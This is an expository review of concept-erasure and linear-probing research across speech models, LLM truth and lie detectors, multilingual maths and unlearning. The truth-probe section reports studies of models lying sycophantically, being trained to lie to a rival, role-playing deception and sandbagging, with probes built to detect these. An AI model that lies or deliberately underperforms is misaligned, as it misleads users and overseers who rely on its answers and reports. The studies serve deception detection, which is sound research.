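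Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, tested whether speaker and phone subspaces might be nearly at right angles because models separate properties that vary independently in speech. They used models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese and added a third concept, the tones that distinguish words in some languages. Speaker and phone subspaces were nearly at right angles for every training language. Tone and phone subspaces were closest to right angles in Mandarin recordings, less close in Vietnamese and least close in Thai. The dependence between tone and phone labels increased in the same order. For sounds at the end of a syllable, it was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai, on a scale where 0 means independence.

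Gubian and colleagues call this result "far from conclusive", and three languages would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. A correlation between tones and phones in the recordings would be a simpler explanation. The average vector for a tone includes a contribution from the phones that tend to accompany it, so if the two correlate, their averages will vary in overlapping directions even if the network stores the two concepts separately. This would also explain why the language of the test recordings mattered more than the language of training.

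*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) suggests that speech models also encode the sounds around the current one in separate subspaces, depending on their position. It proposes that orthogonal subspaces may be a general way for these models to organise information.

### Deleting the speaker directions

The right angles between speaker and phone averages suggest that an eraser could remove speaker information and keep phone information. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting all 40 speaker directions in their largest model. The phone error rate rose only from 25.18% to 25.37%, while the speaker error rate rose from 0.45% to 82.30%. They describe this as removing nearly all the speaker information, but the probe still identified the right speaker 17.7% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for guessing among 40 speakers.

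That test used the same recordings to find the speaker directions and to train the probes. Liu and colleagues also deleted the top 57 speaker directions found in recordings of 251 other people. Accuracy at identifying the original 40 speakers from single frames then fell only to 34.5%.

Erasure did make phones easier to compare across speakers. In one standard test, the vector sequence for one speaker's "aba" should be closer to a second speaker's "aba" than to the second speaker's "apa". On a further 40 speakers, the error rate fell from 4.22% to 4.01% for the largest model and from 7.48% to 6.37% for a smaller one. An affine eraser can't add information for a linear probe, but this test compares distances, and removing differences between voices brings the same sound from two speakers closer together.

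### LEACE and new speakers

Naowarat and colleagues applied their four measures to the eleventh of HuBERT's 12 main layers. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers and used 40 others for the probes, splitting each speaker's frames between training and testing. Before erasure, a linear probe identified the phone in 87.8% of frames and the speaker in 79.9%.

After LEACE erased speakers, phone accuracy stayed at 87.5%, but a new probe could still identify the speaker in 54.4% of frames, compared with 2.7% for guessing. LEACE's guarantee evidently did not carry over to new voices. Erasing phones also left some information behind, though less. A probe could still identify 29.6% of phones, compared with 7.8% for guessing, and speaker accuracy fell by about one point to 78.8%.

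Naowarat and colleagues describe speaker and phone information as highly disentangled, but the high phone accuracy after speaker erasure is weak evidence for this. Deleting 40 random directions left phone accuracy at 87.6%, almost the same as after LEACE. Phone information is so widespread in HuBERT that phones can be predicted from a random subspace of about 40 dimensions with roughly 58% accuracy. An eraser therefore has to remove much more of the speaker information before the phone score becomes a useful lower bound.

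The speaker subspace also captured only part of the speaker information. A probe that saw only LEACE's 40-dimensional subspace identified the new speakers 48.9% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a probe that saw the full vectors. In earlier layers, the subspace did better on this measure, but more speaker information remained after erasure, so no layer had a compact speaker subspace that worked for new speakers.

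#### More speakers and more directions

To find out why LEACE leaked, Naowarat and colleagues refitted it on the recordings used to train the probes. Leakage fell to 2.7%, the guessing rate. Sharing the training data made that inevitable, so the result doesn't show by itself that unfamiliar voices were the problem. But each person had about six minutes of training speech, so errors in the estimated averages were probably small. Fitting the eraser on 1,172 other speakers, with the subspace still limited to 40 dimensions, reduced leakage from 54.4% to 39.7%, which also supports the explanation that unfamiliar voices were the problem.

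They then let the subspace grow. The table gives their results converted to accuracy. Its last two columns give a probe's accuracy at predicting phones from what remains after erasure and from what the eraser deleted.

| Dimensions deleted | Speakers, from the rest | Phones, from the rest | Phones, from the deleted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7% | 87.6% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 87.4% | 16.1% |
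| 200 | 15.4% | 86.8% | 26.5% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 86.0% | 39.5% |
| 400 | 8.7% | 84.8% | 55.1% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 82.9% | 69.8% |
| 600 | 5.3% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 63.4% | 86.1% |

Each row gives a lower bound for a different amount of leakage. The row for 500 dimensions is much stronger evidence of disentanglement than the first experiment, because it shows that phones can be predicted with 82.9% accuracy when speaker accuracy is only about four points above guessing. The 500 deleted dimensions also contain a lot of phone information. This lowers the purity of the deleted part but does not affect the bound, because the remaining 268 dimensions still contain enough phone information.

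Naowarat and colleagues conclude that an eraser can't fully remove linear speaker information without harming phone recognition. Their measurements can't prove this for a particular group of speakers, because a better choice of directions to erase might leave more phone information at the same leakage. But the guardedness theorem gives a reason to expect it for an unlimited population. An affine eraser must delete every direction in which the speakers' average vectors differ. If the averages of 1,172 people differ in all 768 dimensions, as they easily can, the only affine eraser that guards all of their identities sends every frame to the same point. Any useful bound for speaker identity in general therefore has to allow some leakage.

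These probes received one frame at a time. Erasing speaker identity from a whole recording is harder, because people also differ in how long they hold each sound. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) describes a speaker recogniser that received only the sequence of phones and their durations, without pitch or timbre. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally common, was 23.7%, where guessing would give 50%. For the easiest speaker to identify, it was 10.1%. An eraser that removed the voice from every frame would still leave this information in the recording if it preserved each phone and its timing.

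## What has erasure found about truth and language in large language models?

Researchers can use linear probes to build lie detectors for language models using little compute, but they disagree about whether a model represents truth in one direction or in many. Some truth probes work on subjects absent from their training data, while others fail when statements contain negations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both views are partly right. They found some directions that predict truth in every dataset they used, some that work in only one, and some in between.

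### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Their main model was Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Paris is the capital of France"), logical ("99 < 100"), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical (whether an action is wrong). Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, and the ethical ones came from an existing dataset.

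Two more datasets contain lies that depend on the user. For *sycophantic lying*, Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and maths questions, then asked them again with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. Llama counts as lying if it switches from its original answer to the expert's, which it did 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest case, the expert favours Llama's original answer. Llama agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest answers just by detecting agreement.

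In the *expectation-inverted* data, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, a true statement counts as a lie.

Each probe received the model's 8,192-number vectors from layer 33, averaged over the response. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, these probes scored only about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

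The expectation-inverted result is partly due to the labels, which are reversed for those statements, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank them backwards. The probe trained on everything has to score true statements higher in ordinary conversations and lower when the user has asked for dishonesty. No weighted sum of "this is true" and "the user wants lies" can do that, because the label is in effect the XOR of the two. The direction that works everywhere is therefore probably closer to "this is what the context calls for" than to literal truth.

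*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a truth probe can easily pick up something other than truth. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true answer is always the answer the task requires, so the training labels did not distinguish between the two. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the model still encoded the truth.

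### Failed transfer and shared directions

Transfer can fail even when two kinds of data share a direction. Suppose each vector has two coordinates (the numbers are invented). For factual statements, the first coordinate averages 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second averages 3 if true and −3 if false. Both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. For sycophantic answers, the first coordinate behaves the same way, but the second is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 3.

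The best probe for facts gives the second coordinate three times the weight of the first. It is almost perfect on facts but has an AUROC of only 0.56 on sycophantic answers. The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.92 on both. Training a probe only on facts does not favor this shared coordinate, but training it on both datasets does.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-played deception had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They then used labelled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 principal components, but still fitted the probe's weights only to the role-play data. The AUROC rose to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on sandbagging. This shows that a transferable direction existed, but not that a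 researcher could have found it without the sandbagging labels.

The success of a joint probe does not prove that a model uses a shared direction. Suppose a model stores the truth of facts in one coordinate and the truth of sycophantic answers in another, and each coordinate is zero for the other kind of data. Adding the two coordinates gives a probe that works on both kinds, even though the model stores them separately. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions might be combinations of specific ones.

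It also matters that their joint probe was trained on the kind of data it was tested on. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, left the target task out of the training mixture, and performance dropped substantially. Weighted combinations of the other tasks' probes did not recover the target's direction either. That search can miss a shared direction for the same reason that transfer can, because every multiple of the facts probe in the example above still gives too much weight to the second coordinate. But for anyone building a lie detector, the drop in performance matters more, since new kinds of lie won't be in the training data.

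How much sycophancy overlaps with other kinds of falsehood also seems to depend on the model. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth (all except ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in Llama-70B before it was trained as an assistant, and 0.62 after. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports more overlap. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the attention heads that responded most to a user's false belief were also among the most responsive to false statements in general. (Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text.) Probes trained on sycophancy transferred to lying with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

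### Erasing shared directions, then one kind of truth

To find both general and dataset-specific truth directions, Ying and colleagues first ran INLP on all the datasets together. The first five directions it deleted all predicted truth well in every dataset, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading, an existing test of deception. They then also deleted directions that only some of the datasets shared, and ran INLP on each dataset separately. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others.

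So both kinds of direction exist, but the specific ones may not represent truth. In 8,192 dimensions, a probe can use any quirk that separates true from false statements in one dataset, such as how Gemini worded the false ones.

A clear example of this comes from the same Llama model. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) derived a deception direction by having the model play honest and deceptive characters. The direction scored 0.912 on a dataset in which most lies were denials of knowledge that the model had, but checking whether a reply denied knowledge scored 0.916. Among replies with identical wording, the deception direction scored 0.721, within the range for random directions.

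In the second experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase truth for one of the five kinds, then trained new probes on every dataset. Probes for the erased kind performed at chance, while the rest remained nearly perfect on their own data. Before the erasure, probes trained on one kind had transferred to the others. Afterwards, a probe could work on one kind and fail completely on another, depending on which kind it was trained on and which had been erased.

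Suppose LEACE has erased ethical truth, and a new probe trained on fiction still works on empirical facts. That probe must use a direction that predicts truth in fiction and empirical facts but not in ethics. If all five kinds of truth shared a single direction and had no others, erasing it for ethics would have erased it for the rest. If they had five unrelated directions, the probe would not have transferred to facts. Successful transfer after erasure therefore shows that the kinds of truth occupy partly shared subspaces.

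The failures are weaker evidence because a retrained probe may miss a shared direction that survived the erasure, as the facts probe did in the two-coordinate example. Training one probe on both kinds after the erasure would help check this.

The other probes' near-perfect accuracy on their own data is also less impressive than it sounds, because LEACE deleted only one of 8,192 directions.

Ying and colleagues also estimated how much the datasets share by fitting a model to all the transfer scores. The model assigned the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six datasets. However, it assumes that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of contributions from separate subspaces, which is not generally true.

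### Plain and weighted cosines

Many researchers compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Ying and colleagues instead used a cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data, also known as the Mahalanobis cosine:

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data predicted transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine.

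The plain cosine does worse because it counts directions in which the data hardly vary. Two probes with weights (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 1/26, or 0.04. But if only the first coordinate varies in the data, their scores differ by at most a constant, and the weighted cosine is 1. The data from Llama vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so most of a probe's weights may make little difference to its scores.

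The plain cosine also can't show that transfer is better in one direction than in the other, because it is the same whichever dataset is used for testing. In the earlier example of facts and sycophancy, the best probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, 0), and their cosine is 0.32. The weighted cosine is 0.16 on sycophantic answers, where the facts probe scores 0.56, and 0.74 on facts, where the sycophancy probe scores 0.92.

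The R² of 0.98 is largely a mathematical consequence of how the two quantities are defined. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove this for balanced classes with normally distributed scores. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread within each class. If the classes are very well separated in the full representation, then

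AUROC = Φ(s / √2) and weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

When *s* is 1, 2 and 3, the AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98, and the cosine is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83, respectively. These points lie close to a straight line. The proof is not specific to truth, and the relation also held for gender classification and general language benchmarks. Across all the tests, R² was at least 0.93 for the weighted cosine and as low as 0.06 for the plain cosine.

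Al Zami and colleagues found a smaller difference, 0.67 against 0.41, when they compared deception directions built from different families of role-play questions. The weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the target dataset. Anyone with such data can measure transfer directly, so the weighted cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

A small plain cosine between two probes is weak evidence that their concepts are disentangled. When the probes are the best linear predictors of the two concepts on the same data, the weighted cosine is the ρ from the survival formula, so erasing one concept removes a share ρ² of the other's linear R². For example, if the predictors were (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) and only the first coordinate varied, the plain cosine would be 0.04, but erasing either concept would remove all linear information about the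 other.

Researchers still infer independence from small cosines. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models. Most of the cosines were below 0.17, and the paper concludes that the directions occupy nearly independent subspaces. However, the largest cosine for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.10, about six times the 0.016 typical of two random directions in its 4,096-dimensional space.

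### Removing language from maths problems

Models often do better at maths in English than in other languages. One proposed remedy is to weaken the directions that encode language in a model's middle layers, on the theory that they interfere with language-independent reasoning. In *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026), Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues tested what such edits capture and remove, and how they affect the answers. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 7,500 competition problems and 250 grade-school problems, each in the same eleven languages.

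They estimated a language subspace in two ways, first from the differences between the average vectors for each language, and then from the differences between translations of the same problem. At the middle layers where the subspaces did worst, ten dimensions from the first method captured 24% to 45% of the variation between translations of the grade-school problems, and ten from the second captured 30% to 46%. The ten directions of greatest overall variance, found without language labels, captured more of this variation than the first method's ten dimensions in two of the four models. Capturing a lot of this variation therefore does not show that a subspace is specific to language.

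Next, they deleted the subspaces. Before deletion, a linear probe identified the language every time. After they deleted ten dimensions of the first kind, that probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three models but stayed at 95% in the fourth. New probes trained after the deletion were still at least 99.7% accurate in every model, at every layer and with every subspace tested.

Punglia and colleagues conclude that neither subspace contains all the language information, and the guardedness theorem helps to explain why. The averages for eleven languages differ in at most ten directions, so deleting all ten linearly guards language on the competition problems used to find them. But the probes used the grade-school problems, where the averages must still have differed in other directions. LEACE failed on new speakers for much the same reason.

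To see how the edits affected maths, they tried 37 variants on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. While the model read the prompt, the edits weakened the language directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in the later ones. The table gives results for the unedited model and two variants that used the first kind of subspace.

| Edit | Correct answer | Answer in the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
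| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, reduced strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit that produced the most correct answers made the model switch language in about a fifth of its responses. Only three of the 37 variants improved the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language. The best of these raised it by 1.6 percentage points, but Punglia and colleagues chose that variant using the same problems they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new problems.

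Changing the prompt gave similar gains in accuracy without any erasure. When the problem stayed in its original language but the worked examples and the answer cue were in English, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and the share of answers in the problem's language fell by 65 points. The limit of 512 tokens (pieces of words) on each response might also explain the gains from editing. The unedited model hit this limit on 79% of the Telugu problems, so switching to a language that needs fewer tokens could have helped it finish.

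The truth and language studies both show that a probe's failure is poor evidence that information is missing. Factual probes nearly failed on sycophantic lies, and the old language probes mostly failed after deletion, but new probes succeeded in both cases. Both studies also found that deleting the directions estimated from one dataset can leave the same concept almost perfectly readable in another. Language remained so readable that the experiments give no useful lower bound on how separable it is from mathematical ability.

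## Do separately encoded concepts act separately in the model?

A network can encode two concepts in separate directions and still use both for the same output, or use only one of them. Suppose a layer stores the independent concepts A and B as (A, B), and the rest of the network outputs the second coordinate. An eraser can remove either concept without harming the other, but only B affects the output. If the rest of the network outputs the sum of the coordinates, both concepts affect it. Probes and erasers applied to that layer give the same results in both cases, so to find out which concepts a network uses, researchers have to change its representations while it runs and measure the effect on its output.

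### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property from a model's internal vectors, passed the edited vectors through the rest of the model and compared its predictions before and after. They used INLP to erase six properties, one at a time, from the last layer of BERT. Before any erasure, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time, which was easy because the word itself was in the input.

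| Erased property | Linear probe before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

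A probe found phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the guessing rate of about 59%, yet erasing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six is a small sample.

Elazar and colleagues also hid the word BERT had to predict, which lowered its normal accuracy to 57%. Erasing the 12 parts of speech then cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After this erasure, BERT often replaced grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example "and" with "rotate". Removing random directions instead left accuracy on conjunctions at 73%. The concentration of errors on grammatical words is better evidence than the overall drop that BERT uses part of speech, because general damage would be unlikely to affect mainly those words.

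The first two rows of the table are the least reliable. To erase grammatical relations, INLP projected out 738 directions, some of them probably redundant, from a space of only 768 dimensions. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can also ruin a classifier that never used the erased concept.

### The same experiment with smaller edits

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these erasures with methods that change the representations less. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each erasure, with its accuracy after erasing an equal number of random directions in brackets. Accuracy without erasure was again 94%.

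| Erased property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those properties. With the other two erasers, random deletion made almost no difference, so the drop must come from the particular directions they removed. That drop was much smaller than with INLP. For example, erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE.

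The size of the drop also doesn't measure how much BERT relies on a property. Mean projection and LEACE delete the same directions, yet mean projection lowered accuracy twice as much for grammatical relations. The layer that predicts words was frozen, so the choice of erasure method mattered, as it did in Holstege and colleagues' experiment with stereotypes.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final layer. If the eraser had removed only the target property, accuracy should recover fully. Full recovery would be 97% or 98% rather than the original 94%, because Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to *unedited* vectors also raised accuracy by three or four points. Accuracy rose to nearly 97% after mean projection and LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% after INLP.

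The choice of erasure method can also change where a model appears to use a concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, whereas INLP did the most damage at layer 6.

They then used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of seven LLaMA and Pythia models. In the smallest LLaMA model, this raised the average loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. They conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. But in three of the four Pythia models, the loss rose above 2.66 bits, the loss of a model that ignores context and predicts only from token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so part of the increase probably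 comes from a more general breakdown.

### What a drop or a null result means

If deleting a concept's directions causes a drop in performance that deleting random directions doesn't, the output depends on the deleted directions. This doesn't show that the model uses the named concept, because those directions may also encode a correlated one. Deletion may also produce vectors unlike any the later layers received in training, so *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats removing a component as a stress test rather than a measure of what that component normally does.

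If erasing a concept does not change a model's performance, the model did not need the deleted directions at that layer for that task, but it may still have used the concept in an earlier layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and erased phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers instead of its last layer, word prediction got slightly worse.

Later layers can also rebuild the concept, for example from the vectors for other words. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers at a time, with the words visible, and probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A null result is therefore much more convincing if new probes also fail at every later layer.

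### Steering one concept can change several

Amnesic probing tests one concept at a time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether changing one concept inside a model affects others. They used a grammar to generate sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some sentences in the training data to control how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, correlated.

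The study used linear probes and sparse autoencoders on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a longer list of numbers, called *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

The concepts were well separated by the usual measures. Each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. Probes identified concepts consistently until the correlation in the training data passed 0.5. Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, although fully capturing a concept generally took about ten features.

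For each value of a concept, Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its normal maximum. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. The features increased their own concepts, as intended, but many also changed other concepts.

They defined a feature's *selectivity* as the size of its effect on its target value, divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of all other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, types of autoencoder and training correlations, so a typical feature changed the other concepts, taken together, more than its own. The sum covers up to nine values, so the effect on any one of them was usually smaller than the effect on the target value. The pattern was similar whether the labels' correlation in the training data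 was 0.1 or 0.9, so that correlation doesn't explain it.

Interactions between features don't explain it either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change in a concept's log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each alone, with an R² of at least 0.98.

A small example shows how effects can add up perfectly without being selective. Suppose a layer stores sentiment in its first coordinate and domain in its second, and the rest of the model gives positive words the score

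x₁ + 0.5x₂

Raising the domain coordinate by 2 raises this score by 1, although the two concepts are at right angles and an eraser could remove either without changing the other. The effect of raising both coordinates is the sum of the two separate effects. In general, if the rest of the model is linear, adding a vector v to the representation changes an output score by u · v, where u contains the score's sensitivity to each coordinate. The angle between the two concepts' directions doesn't appear in this formula. Concepts in separate subspaces can still affect the same score, because later layers can combine them.

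Some of this mixing may be reasonable, since a language model trained on ordinary text has presumably learned that certain domains and sentiments go together, even if the labels in a synthetic dataset are nearly independent. Some may also come from the autoencoder, which uses one set of weights to detect a feature and another to write it back into the vector. A feature that responds to only one concept can therefore still write a vector that points partly along the directions of other concepts.

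Setting a feature to five times its maximum also produces unusual vectors, which a probe trained on normal ones may misread. Measuring the text that the steered model writes would test behaviour more directly.

### Steering along truth directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether moving a model's vectors along their shared and dataset-specific truth directions makes it favour true answers. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their measure was

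log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer.

Steering along the directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the shared direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer therefore rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively. The effects were larger, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly. The helpful directions made wrong answers less likely and left the probability of correct ones unchanged.

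Steering along the direction that best detects falsehood across many situations was therefore a poor way to make the model more accurate. Ying and colleagues suggest that only the specific directions may influence the output. If the shared direction is just a combination of them, steering along it also pushes the model along directions unrelated to the question.

The choice of test probably matters too, since the questions were all factual, which suits directions learned from factual statements. Specific directions helped only on average, and the one specific to sycophancy did more harm than the shared one. The effects are small enough that a comparison with random directions of the same length would be useful.

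If steering a model strongly along a direction changes its output, the direction can influence the model, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. Erasure tests for that reliance. If deleting the direction changes the output, the model was relying on it, or at least on something stored there.

### Removing either concept

In most erasure experiments, researchers remove only one thing and compare the damage to two abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, using models trained on both text and images. They took the direction from the average visual vector to the average text vector and deleted it while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following navigation instructions on a grid fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy at evaluating logical expressions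 rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

Zhang and colleagues call this a double dissociation, but the term normally requires two removals. Removing the first thing must damage one ability and spare the other, and removing the second must do the reverse.

The second removal matters because a one-way result could also arise if both tasks depend on the same resource and one needs more of it. Any damage to that resource would hurt the more demanding task first, which would look like a selective effect. Zhang and colleagues ran further tests and report that differences in difficulty don't explain their result.

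In a double dissociation, the first removal hurts task 1 more than the second does, and the second hurts task 2 more than the first does. This rules out a single resource shared by both tasks, provided that both get worse as the resource shrinks, because each removal would have to leave less of the resource than the other.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reports a double dissociation between abstract patterns and topics in the language model Qwen3.8-27B. One such pattern is the tipping point, which can appear in a text about ecology or politics. For each pattern and each topic, Nordfors identified a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total, then zeroed all the neurons in one set and asked the model to name a text's pattern and its topic.

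For a text about a collapsing ecosystem, the unedited model labelled the pattern a critical transition and the subject ecosystem resilience. With the ecology neurons silenced, it still described a critical phenomenon but labelled the subject biophysics. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, it labelled the pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect and the subject "Ecological Nonsense". A second text, about a deadlocked legislature, produced a similar double dissociation. Silencing the same number of random neurons changed neither answer.

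This shows that such a dissociation can occur, but not how often. Nordfors chose the published cases after running the test on all the texts, and says that silencing a pattern usually removed that pattern but spared the topic less often. The paper shows 14 texts in which the topic survived, and tests the reverse on only two of them, both about tipping points. It doesn't describe how Nordfors found the neurons. Nordfors also counted the topic as preserved when the model answered "Ecological Nonsense" and then said that the text's terminology did not exist in real ecology, which looks like damage to more than one pattern.

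Even a clean double dissociation doesn't show that two abilities use separate parts of a network. Nordfors found that most neurons contribute to several patterns and topics. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal gives language models symptoms like those of two human language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. With heads that tied in the rankings excluded, the sets for the two disorders shared 383 heads across the models, compared with 156 expected by chance.

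### Does separation reduce damage?

If entanglement matters for behaviour, removing knowledge from a model should do less damage when the model stores that knowledge more separately. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by training six language models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. Each had 254 million parameters and was trained on the same English Wikipedia articles, of which biology made up about 3.7%.

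In each of a model's 16 blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. During a final phase of training, biology articles could change only these reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts, so the model had to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole model as usual. This phase took up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model.

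Wybitul and colleagues then compared each model's final-layer vectors for biology articles with those for other articles. The two groups were further apart, on three measures of distance, in models with a longer special phase. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fell into two clusters.

Next, they applied three methods of *unlearning*, which changes a trained model's weights to remove some of its knowledge:

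- *Weighted gradient ascent* raises the model's loss on biology while lowering it on other text.
- *Weight divergence regularization* trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- *Representation misdirection* pushes the internal vectors for biology towards random directions while holding the vectors for other text in place.

They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With gradient ascent and representation misdirection, the damage on other topics was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the model with ordinary training. With weight divergence, the damage was smaller by a factor of only 1.3, and the error ranges overlapped. On topics close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, separation again reduced the damage from gradient ascent by a factor of about four, but there was no clear pattern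 with representation misdirection.

This is the most direct evidence so far that separation predicts damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement without changing other things. Their training also concentrated biology knowledge in a few known parts of the network, which might make it easier to remove even if the representations were no more separate. They ran each unlearning setting five times but trained only one model for each level of separation, so the main comparison is between two clusters of three models.

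They also use "entanglement" in a different sense from the one that erasers define. They measured how far apart two groups of texts lie, which is closer to how easily a probe could tell a biology article from another article. Two groups can be far apart even when the knowledge needed for each shares directions. A more direct test would be to erase biological concepts from each of the six models, measure the interference with other concepts, and check whether that interference predicts the damage from unlearning.
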